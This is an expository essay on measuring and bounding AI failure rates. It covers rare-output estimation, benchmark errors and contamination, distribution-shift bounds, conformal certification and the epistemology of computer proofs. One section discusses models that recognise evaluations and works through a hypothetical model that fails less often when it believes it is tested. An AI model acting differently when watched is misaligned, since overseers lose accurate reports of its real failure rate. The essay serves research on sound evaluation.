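Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a model's internal activity could provide an estimate without such a search. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often a model that always outputs its most probable next token would output a particular rare token.

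The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Two of the methods, both forms of importance sampling, searched for prompts that lead to the rare token.

Another method extrapolates from the list of numbers that the model computes just before it chooses a token. It splits the list from each run into two parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b, so the 65,536 runs can yield up to 4.3 billion artificial lists. The estimate is the share of these lists that would produce the rare token. This works if a and b are independent, but the split ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

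The two forms of importance sampling performed best overall, followed by the method of recombining lists. Wu and Hilton point out that this order can reverse. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. Treating the code as random gives a good estimate, one in 2²⁵⁶, without a search.

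Hilton's organization, the Alignment Research Center, has since made it a goal to match or beat sampling by analyzing how a network works. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while seeing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions were not independent and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

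So far, the approach beats sampling mainly on networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies simple layered networks before any training. Its method calculates the averages, spreads and similar statistics of the numbers in each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. With the same amount of computation as N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error under 30%.

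The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), compares this method with four others at probabilities below 1/N. Ordinary sampling did worst, worse even than always answering zero. Sampling usually gives zero too, but when the event does appear in the sample, the estimate is far too high.

The method can't estimate the failure rate of a working language model because training creates structure that the method doesn't yet track. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. Its long-term plan, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

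### Which method is best depends on the scoring

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would score infinity, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A user who needs such an estimate doesn't know the true probabilities, so they couldn't make that adjustment.

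Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the earlier score with one that stays finite when the estimated probability is zero. They found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The new score also lets the assessor choose how much more heavily to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

The same paper also introduces a method that estimates the probability of a rare token in stages. It starts with many possible lists of the model's internal numbers, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth survive each of eight stages, the estimate is (1/10)⁸, or one in 100 million. The starting lists come from a distribution fitted to the model's activity, so a poor fit makes the estimate unreliable.

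When the score treated underestimates and overestimates about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining lists could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer it for that reason.

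For rare answers to a single prompt, the method of Yang and colleagues has the best results at probabilities down to one in a billion, but only on models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Repeating the estimates often enough to measure their accuracy would have taken too much computation on larger models. Angell and colleagues tested larger models, including some with more than 8 billion weights, but at probabilities of around one in 10,000. For rare prompts, Kim and colleagues measured rates of a few in 10,000 on capable models, while the tests near one in a billion used transformers with at most four layers.

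### Why an estimate is not a bound

Suppose the billing assistant also gets every question about a certain rare currency wrong, and one question in 10,000 is about that currency. Its true failure rate is then 0.015%. The test with 500 leap-day questions has a 95% chance of including no currency questions, in which case the estimate stays near 0.005%, a third of the true rate. In the other 5% of tests, one currency question adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, making it more than ten times too high. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many tests, but the operator runs only one test and so gets an estimate that is either far too low or far too high.

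An upper limit has to allow for failures that the test didn't target. The 500 ordinary questions, all answered correctly, support a limit of 0.6%, which is 120 times the estimate. A test of 1,000 ordinary questions with no failures would support a limit of 0.3%. Concentrating on leap days therefore gives a better estimate of the known failure but a looser limit on unknown ones.

Forecasts from the worst queries can miss a failure in the same way. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model reveal private data. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of not including the phrase. The ten highest scores then come from other queries, and a line through them can't predict the roughly 20,000 failures that the phrase will cause in a billion uses, however precisely those ten queries are measured.

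Someone who uses these methods can answer that a forecast with a good record doesn't need a proof. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for harmful requests were within a factor of ten of the value measured in the larger sample. Kim and colleagues repeated their tests 100 times and found that their 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. An assessor can therefore measure how far off a method usually is and allow for that error.

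This is a good reason to use the methods, but they have been tested only on failures that a larger sample could reveal. Jones and colleagues didn't test forecasts for billions of queries because checking them would have been too expensive. The probabilities of the rarest events that Yang and colleagues used could be established independently. Success on those events supports an estimate of how often an agent will delete a customer's database only if that failure is as easy to find.

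Once a model is in use, developers can keep tracking the highest probability seen so far and update the forecast as queries arrive, as Jones and colleagues suggest. If that probability rises gradually, developers may have time to act before the first failure. A failure with a single unusual trigger, like the phrase above, can happen without this warning.

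## Whether measured reliability carries over to new data

A failure rate measured in tests can rise or fall when users' inputs differ from the test inputs. A theorem limits the rise if the size of that difference is known. It rarely is for language models, so the evidence comes mainly from studies that retested models on corrected questions, on new questions or with real users.

### How far a change of inputs can move a failure rate

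Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test and Q(x) its probability in use. Some inputs are more common in use than in the test. The total variation distance d is the probability that these inputs gain:

d = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)), over all x with Q(x) > P(x)

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no input in common. With e(x) for the probability of an error on input x, the failure rate in use minus the failure rate in the test is Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) × e(x). Inputs that became rarer contribute nothing or less than nothing to this sum. The others contribute at most Q(x) − P(x) each, since e(x) is at most 1. Therefore

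failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in the test + d

If a system fails on 2% of test inputs and the distance is 0.3, it fails on at most 32% of inputs in use. This limit can't be lowered without further information, because the imaginary model that fails on every long division reaches it. When long divisions go from 2% of the questions to 50%, the model's failure rate rises by 48 percentage points, the most that a distance of 0.48 allows.

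If a worst-case guarantee keeps e(x) at or below some value b, the shift adds at most b × d to the failure rate. For example, two rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test err with probability at most 1/16 on any number, so no change of inputs can add more than 6.25 percentage points. Nobody has such a guarantee for a language model's answers to open questions, so b stays at 1.

The theorem also assumes that the standard of correctness stays the same. When a tax law changes, the same question may need a different answer. The failure rate then rises even though the distance is 0.

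The main difficulty is finding d. Suppose an operator has 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 prompts from users, all different. The operator can't tell by counting shared prompts whether the two samples come from the same distribution or from distributions with nothing in common, because even two samples from the same distribution of long texts will hardly ever share a prompt.

It is easier to show that d is large than that it is small. Given an input from an equal mix of test and real inputs, the best possible guesser identifies its source with probability (1 + d)/2, so anyone who is right 80% of the time shows that d is at least 0.6. A guesser who does no better than chance is only weak evidence that d is small, because a better guesser may exist. Failure rates can also show that d is large. If a fixed system fails 10 percentage points more often on one distribution than on another, the two distributions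 are at least 0.1 apart.

### Flawed and leaked test questions

A measured failure rate can be wrong even for the test's own distribution. If the answer key to a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is wrong on 5% of questions, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that has learned the key's mistakes and fails on another 5% of questions also scores 95%, but its true failure rate is 10%.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to separate real failures from such mistakes. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One problem about cows mentioned ten stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. For GSM8K, a set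 of grade-school maths problems, the paper's text says 5% of the questions were faulty, but its table lists 27 of 300, or 9%. Both figures are minimums, since the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the key.

Faulty questions explained more than half of the apparent failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks, but the rest were real errors. On most of the cleaned-up benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 answered every question correctly. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" is. Most of the models gave the wrong answer. When asked which of two events came later, several models named the earlier one over 85% of the time. Developers had stopped using these benchmarks once scores reached about 95% and had blamed the remaining errors on bad questions, so nobody had much reason to look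 for such patterns.

Grading errors can hide failures or count correct answers as failures. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of whether models can repair software, contains 500 real bugs from public projects, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

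*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, reports that the best score on the benchmark had reached 97% by September 2026. A system with that score fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. It could have guessed some of the unstated names from the surrounding code, as a good programmer might, or it could have seen the original repair in its training data, a problem known as contamination.

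OpenAI found evidence of the latter. It used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact repair from a short snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its repair given only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

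On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company retracted its earlier recommendation. An automated review with a final human judgment had flagged 200 tasks, and a separate team of engineers had flagged 249. Some tests were too strict and rejected correct work, which lowers scores, while others checked too little and accepted incomplete work, which raises them. The engineers named too little checking as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. If a model passed all the tasks the engineers placed in that group with incomplete repairs, its true failure rate would be 9.4 percentage points above the measured one.

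*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tries to repair the benchmark. Its auditors also flagged 200 tasks, and the new version keeps 642 of the 731, some of them corrected. One faulty task required the model to report the name of a directory. Two systems did so and answered "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the original programmer had removed the ending without saying so.

Contamination is harder to measure than faulty grading. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models named the file containing a bug up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% for other projects. The higher figure may reflect memory, but *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that the problems in SWE-bench Verified were selected for clear descriptions, which would also make the right file easier to find. The same paper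 examined nine benchmark set-ups and found that many were open to contamination, with fewer confirmed cases. Showing that a particular system used a public solution requires separate evidence from showing that the solution was public.

Contamination can make a measured failure rate too low. Suppose a model has memorized a share m of the test questions, never fails on those, and fails on the others as often as it would on new ones. Its failure rate on new questions is then the measured rate divided by 1 − m. If it has memorized a fifth of the test, a measured rate of 8% means a rate of 10% on new questions. For a model that fails on 10% of new questions to have a measured rate of 1%, it would have to have memorized nine-tenths of the test.

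### New questions of the same kind

Researchers can avoid both memorized answers and guesswork about m by writing a new test to the old recipe. The best-known attempt predates today's language models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on which researchers had been comparing image classifiers for almost ten years. They took new pictures from the same sources, gave workers the same instructions and tested a decade's worth of classifiers on the result. Every one of them did worse. These are some of the failure rates on ImageNet:

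| Classifier | Original pictures | New pictures | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.7 points |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 11.3 points |
| VGG-19 | 25.8% | 38.1% | 12.3 points |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 points |

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the increase. Chance in drawing the new pictures could account for only about one percentage point, since there were 10,000 of them. The second possible cause was that developers had tuned their classifiers to the old test pictures over the years. The most recent classifiers had been tuned the most, so they should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The remaining cause was a difference between the distributions of old and new pictures, and the researchers could make the increase almost disappear by keeping only the easiest new pictures.

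People who tried to copy a distribution using the original instructions apparently ended up at a distance of about 0.1 or more from it. Recht and colleagues note that there is usually no precise definition of the original or the new distribution, and that building a dataset involves many small choices.

The same experiment is also good evidence for transfer. Classifiers that did better on the old pictures did better on the new ones, in almost exactly the same order, and the two rates lay close to a straight line. In terms of failure rates, the line for ImageNet is

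new failure rate ≈ 9.2 points + 1.11 × old failure rate

For ResNet-152 this gives 33.3%, and the measured value is 33.0%. Someone who has tested a few dozen classifiers on both sets could therefore test another on just the old set and make a good guess at its result on the new one, assuming it follows the same pattern as the others.

A steady pattern across models is enough to choose the best one, but someone who needs a low failure rate also needs to know the rate itself. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier remained the best on the new data, but its failure rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The lines are also least reliable where failures are rarest. The ImageNet line predicts a 9.2% failure rate on the new pictures for a classifier with no failures on the old ones, but this is an extrapolation, since no classifier came near zero.

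Five years later, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did the same for language models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K, without help from language models. The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded those where the two answers differed. After they made further checks and matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, 1,205 problems remained.

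They also tested whether GSM8K and GSM1k were alike. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. The two sets match very closely, though this shows only that people couldn't see a difference.

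The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that lost more also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had seen some of it, but differences in that probability accounted for only 36% of the variation in rank. The leading models of the time lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues think that these models may well have seen the old problems too but reason well enough not to need them. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral kept the benchmark out of the training data for just that model. Even the models that lost most hadn't merely memorized answers. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems.

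Accuracy seems to have fallen for different reasons in the two replications. Image classifiers of the 2010s did worse because the new pictures were a little harder. Some language models did worse because they had probably seen the old problems, while others were almost as accurate on the new ones. A small drop on new grade-school problems is weaker evidence about a task such as software repair, where each problem comes with its own project and hidden tests.

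Some programming benchmarks avoid contamination by adding new tasks as programmers create them. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live as two that still do this. LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from programming contests, and its last public set covers the months up to September 2025. An uncontaminated test of a 2026 model therefore has to use contests held after the model's training data ends. Even then, a lower score on the new tasks may mean that the model had memorized the old ones or that the new ones are harder.

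### Real users and recognized tests

New test questions written by the same method as the old ones still resemble them more than they resemble what people type. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at Oxford measured that difference for medical advice in a randomized study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of ten medical situations. Each person had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

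| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

In the study by Bean and colleagues, people with a model did no better than the control group. The failure rate for identifying the condition was about 5% for the models alone and over 65% for people who used them. Part of this gap is distribution shift, because people left out symptoms that the written description contained. Part of it is a change in what counts as a failure, because the study graded the person's conclusion and people sometimes passed over a correct suggestion. The total variation bound covers only the distribution shift. Results on exam questions and with simulated patients also failed to predict how the real participants would do. The three models are now old. Better ones may ask for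 missing symptoms more often, but a test that gives them the full description can't show whether they do.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test higher 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

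Ratings of this kind also give a lower bound on the distance between the distributions. If that distance is d, no rater can put the test first more than 1 − (1 − d)²/2 of the time. A score of 83% therefore means that d was at least 0.42 in this collection, apart from sampling error. With d at 0.42, a measured failure rate of 2% would guarantee only that the rate in use is at most 44%. The true d is quite possibly larger, which would raise that limit.

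This limit describes what could happen, and whether it does depends on how the model acts on its guess about whether it is being tested. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests but also mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. It fails 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise.

| | Believes it is in a test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 80% | 2.8% |
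| Use | 10% | 9.1% |

The test understates the failure rate by a factor of more than three. More test questions of the same kind would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not correct the error. If the model failed equally often whether or not it believed it was being tested, its ability to recognize tests would not bias the result, so measuring that ability alone doesn't show how far to distrust a test.

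By grading a random sample of answers after release, an operator can get a test-based bound for current use without accounting for each of these causes separately. The difference from the earlier figure combines the effects of everything that changed. Comparing the two figures requires the same grading rules in both periods and large samples. If 20 of 1,000 answers failed before release and 35 of 1,000 afterwards, the increase is 1.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.9. The operator also learns of any increase only after users have received the answers.

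### Correcting for a known shift

If the operator knows how the mix of inputs has changed, they can use old test results to estimate the failure rate for the new mix. Suppose a billing assistant answers 1,000 labelled questions. Of these, 900 are about bills, with 9 failures, and 100 are about refunds, with 20 failures. The overall failure rate is 2.9%. Then the company changes its refund policy, and half of all new questions are about refunds.

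Each refund question now counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each billing question 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The weighted failures are 9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5 = 105, or 10.5% of 1,000. Importance sampling weights data by the same kind of ratio. Because 100 refund questions now carry half the total weight, the 1,000 questions are only about as informative as 360 drawn from the new mix.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies such weights when choosing the cut-off for a set of possible answers. The cut-off becomes the score at which the weights reach 90% of a total that includes the new question's own weight, instead of the 180th of 199 scores. The guarantee is exact if the weights are exact and only the mix has changed. If the new refund policy makes old refund answers wrong, the weights don't help.

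Two papers from August and September 2026 examine such guarantees for systems that may decline to answer. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study certificates stating that at least 90% of the answers a system gives are right. Because they consider a valid method useless if it hardly ever issues a certificate, they calculate how many labelled answers an operator needs for an 80% chance of getting one. If there are several groups of users or topics, each needs its own certificate, and the 5% risk of a false one is divided among them.

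| Groups | True share of wrong answers | Labelled answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Certifying fifty groups instead of one multiplies the number of examples needed per group by only 2.5. A failure rate close to the permitted 10% increases that number far more. A system that is only just good enough may therefore never be certified, even if its inputs don't change. In a test on tool calls by Qwen2.5-14B, raising the required share of correct calls from 80% to 90% reduced the certified share of calls from 79% to 17%.

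To study shift, Priye and colleagues used CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning that they match nothing the assistant can do, so acting on one is always a mistake. When the researchers raised the share of such requests to 30%, the old thresholds let through so many that only 75.3% of answers were right. They tried several repairs:

| Change | Repair | Right among answered | Requests answered |
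|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% severity, right answers turned wrong | new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% severity, right answers turned wrong | new labels | no certificate | none |

Exact weights restored the guarantee, but the assistant then passed more than half of the requests to a person. When a program that had learned to tell old requests from new ones estimated the weights, the assistant answered more requests but missed the 90% target.

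In the last two rows, the researchers kept the mix of requests the same but turned some confident right answers into wrong ones. Every weight is then 1, so reweighting changes nothing, and only newly labelled requests can reveal the added errors. At a severity of 5%, these new labels were enough for a new certificate covering about half of the requests. At 10%, no repetition of the experiment produced a certificate.

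Priye and colleagues also tested an alarm that checks labels for 5% of the traffic. For a milder change, with a severity of 2.5%, it went off within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Such an alarm may well catch a large change, but it does little to protect people whose requests arrive before it goes off.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that the system answer at least a given share of new questions and get at most a given share of those answers wrong. Without the minimum share, a system could meet the error limit by declining nearly every question. The operator has labelled questions from the old distribution and unlabelled questions from the new one. As in weighted conformal prediction, the answers to any given question are assumed to be as likely to be right as before.

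Liu and colleagues prove that if the operator knows only that no question has become more than twice as common, no method can be both safe and useful in every case, however much data it has. Take a system that must answer half of the questions with at most half of its answers wrong. For any amount of data, there is a situation in which the system could answer three-quarters of the questions within that limit, but any method that rarely issues false certificates will refuse to certify it at least half the time. The reason is roughly the same one that makes d hard to find. When questions hardly ever repeat, the operator can't tell from samples which ones have become more common, and the system may fail on those.

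Liu and colleagues address this problem by assuming that questions fall into groups fixed in advance, and that all questions within a group rise or fall in frequency together, as in the refund example. A method can then estimate one weight per group and allow for the error in each estimate. They tried this in 1,024 simulated settings.

| Weights | Settings certified | Settings with a clear excess of false certificates |
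|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated, with allowance for error | 8 | 0 |
| Estimated and taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |

The careful method is safe but rarely certifies anything. In one setting where it and the version with exact weights both succeeded, the careful method needed about a million samples to certify every time, 64 times as many as the other version. Some of that gap comes from other differences between the two versions.

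They then tested a realistic case in which the labelled questions came from SQuAD, about Wikipedia passages, and the new ones from NewsQA, about news articles. To be certified, the system had to answer at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The careful method issued no certificates in 2,000 trials, 1,000 with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method that treated its estimates as exact issued a certificate in 999 of the 1,000 Llama trials, and 27.8% of the answers it certified were wrong.

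Labelled NewsQA questions that the method had not used suggest that it was right not to certify either model. With at most 10% of its answers wrong, Llama could have answered about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even with 20% of answers allowed to be wrong, DeepSeek could have answered only about 53%. More data would not have produced a certificate for either model, because neither was good enough at the task.

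These results are consistent with Shen's finding that thresholds chosen to meet a limit on one benchmark did not meet it on another. They also show that a guarantee under distribution shift requires knowing what changed, at a level of detail that the data can support.

### Adjusting as feedback arrives

One kind of guarantee needs no knowledge of the shift at all. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed it in 2021, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. A simple version works for multiple-choice questions. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the system returns all options that score at or below a cut-off, and here the scores run from 0 to 1. A miss is a question whose right answer isn't among them. To keep misses at 10% in the long run:

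1. Start with any cut-off between 0 and 1.
2. Return the options for the next question, then find out the right answer.
3. After a miss, raise the cut-off by 0.045.
4. After a hit, lower it by 0.005.

Nine hits cancel one miss, so the cut-off stays level only if a tenth of the questions are misses. It can't drift far either. Above 1, the system returns every option and can't miss, so the cut-off falls. Below 0, it returns nothing and always misses, so the cut-off rises. After T questions with M misses, the cut-off has moved by 0.05 × (M − 0.1 × T), and this can't be much more than 1 in either direction. Dividing by 0.05 × T gives

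|M/T − 10%| ≤ 1.05 / (0.05 × T)

After 10,000 questions, the miss rate lies between 9.79% and 10.21%. The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds for any sequence of questions, including one an adversary picks. In that respect it resembles Rabin's bound for primality tests more than a bound based on test results.

However, its guarantee is weaker, because the rate is an average over the whole sequence, which may include stretches with many more misses. Suppose the cut-off is 0.4 when the subject changes, and all the right answers now score 0.9. The system misses twelve questions in a row before the cut-off passes 0.9, and then returns to missing one in ten. If those twelve questions all came from patients with the same rare illness, the long-run rate would be of little use to those patients.

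The method also depends on step 2, which is harder for some systems than others. A weather service learns every day whether it was right, and the operator of a program that suggests code may soon learn whether the code runs. The operator of a chatbot that advises someone to stay at home seldom learns what happened next. An operator who pays experts to label a random 5% of the questions can run the same procedure on those alone. Adjusting the cut-off still takes twelve labelled misses, and by then about 240 users will have received an answer set that lacks the right answer.

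## Whether it matters that reliability is known only from experience

An operator can have good reason to rely on a language model because of its long record of right answers, or on a primality test because of a theorem. Philosophers disagree about whether these reasons differ in kind or only in strength. They have argued about this most closely in mathematics, where a computer's output is sometimes the only evidence for a theorem. They call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone and empirical if it rests partly on observation.

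### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them all, because checking them by hand would have taken too long.

This didn't fit what *Revisiting 'The New 4CT Problem'* calls the traditional view of proof. On that view, proofs give a priori knowledge and certainty, and a reader can survey them, meaning take in the whole argument. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out that no mathematician had seen a complete proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought belief in it rested on an argument like this:

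1. The computer reported that every case had passed.
2. Carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
3. Therefore every case passes, and the theorem is true.

People can only learn from experience whether the second step is true, so Tymoczko concluded that knowledge of the theorem is empirical. He wrote that this knowledge "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments" (reproduced in *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*). *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg, 2025) mentions an instrument that did go wrong, the early Pentium processor, which divided certain numbers incorrectly. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault when his programs for generating primes produced errors.

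Some mathematicians share Tymoczko's unease. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, describes a computer search, completed in 1989, which showed that a certain 111-by-111 table of zeros and ones doesn't exist. He considers it legitimate to worry about depending wholly on software. Astronomers depend on telescopes, but observational error has always been part of their science.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that traditional proofs also need the empirical premise that people have done the calculations correctly. The written part of Appel and Haken's proof supports their point. According to Lipton's *the four color theorem* (2009), several of the proof's details were wrong and needed fixing. Lipton tends to believe the proof anyway, but says he has no first-hand knowledge of it and relies on what he knows about the people involved.

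In 1998, the philosopher Tyler Burge gave a different answer, which starts from memory. Someone working through a long proof has to remember which intermediate results she has already proved. She reasons directly from those results, without first testing her memory and inferring them from its good record. Memory only keeps the results available. Burge calls such a process purely preservative, which means that it contributes nothing to the justification, according to his definition as Malmgren quotes it in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*

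Burge holds that people may trust a resource such as memory unless they have a reason to doubt it. A computer can play the same role if it carries out steps that its users understand. Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which arrangement the program was checking and how. On Burge's view, the machine carried out their reasoning, and the proof doesn't need the premise that programs are reliable, just as an ordinary proof doesn't need the line "my memory is reliable".

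This changes the role of reliability, but reliability is still necessary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge thinks such trust is warranted only if it comes from a reliable competence, though the person need not be able to show this. The article also reports that he once argued that people can gain purely a priori knowledge from what others tell them, but later called this a large mistake, because a listener has to perceive the words. That retraction concerned testimony, but a mathematician also has to perceive a printout. If the same reasoning applies, even the best computer proof gives knowledge that is slightly empirical.

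Both sides accept that Appel and Haken had to test their program before relying on it. Tymoczko would count the tests as part of the evidence for the theorem. Burge's defenders say the tests only establish that the machine can do this kind of reasoning. The probability that the machine made a mistake is the same under either description.

### Opaque models and transparent checkers

In 2025, the philosophers Duede and Davey argued that Burge's answer does not cover neural networks, because it applies only to transparent programs, whose users understand the procedure and can see how the code carries it out. They imagine a network trained to recognize which arrangements can be coloured with four colours. It makes no errors in testing and then reports that all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases pass. That would be strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, but nobody could say how the network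 had classified any particular case. Duede and Davey call the resulting belief inductively justified, meaning that it rests on the network's record in testing.

A model can still lead to a priori knowledge if people check what it produces. In the cap set problem, each point is a list of 0s, 1s and 2s, and the task is to collect as many points as possible so that no three different points add up to zero, mod 3, in every position. For lists of eight digits, the record was 496 points until a language model helped find a program that produced 512. Mathematicians then checked the set themselves.

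When a proof is too long for people to read, Duede and Davey would have a program check it. If the program checks the proof line by line as a person would, it is as transparent as Appel and Haken's program. Its result then gives a priori knowledge, even if nobody understands how the model found the proof. Georges Gonthier has checked the whole four-colour theorem with a proof assistant. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, the kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light has fewer than 500 lines, and HOL Light's creator has also checked the code with other proof checkers.

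A primality test is transparent in a way that a language model is not, since anyone who knows the algorithm can follow how a base shows that a number is composite. A user can know a priori that at most a quarter of the bases fail to show this for a composite number and, on Burge's view, can also know a priori that a particular number has passed thirty rounds. Even so, it doesn't follow that the number is prime.

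Transparency requires an explanation of why a model's calculations lead to right answers, because in principle anyone could already follow each step of a language model's arithmetic. People lack that explanation for language models but have one for some small networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues worked out how their transformers find the largest of four numbers and used that explanation in proofs of the transformers' accuracy. Opacity therefore depends partly on how far research has progressed, and it may decrease.

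A transparent program can also be wrong. GMP's code was open to inspection, but its primality test used predictable bases, so someone could construct a composite number that was certain to pass as prime. On Burge's view, a user who understood the algorithm and had no reason to doubt it could have been entitled to trust that false result.

### Why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs

Mathematicians don't accept a pass in the Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime, however many rounds it has passed. Fallis (2013), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, maintains that they have no good epistemic grounds for rejecting such evidence completely, meaning no grounds to do with truth and knowledge. His case, as Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, sets it out, is that every proposed difference also excludes proofs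 that mathematicians do accept:

- Certainty can't be the difference. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, runs to about 10,000 pages. No single person has followed all of it, and it almost certainly contains invalid steps.
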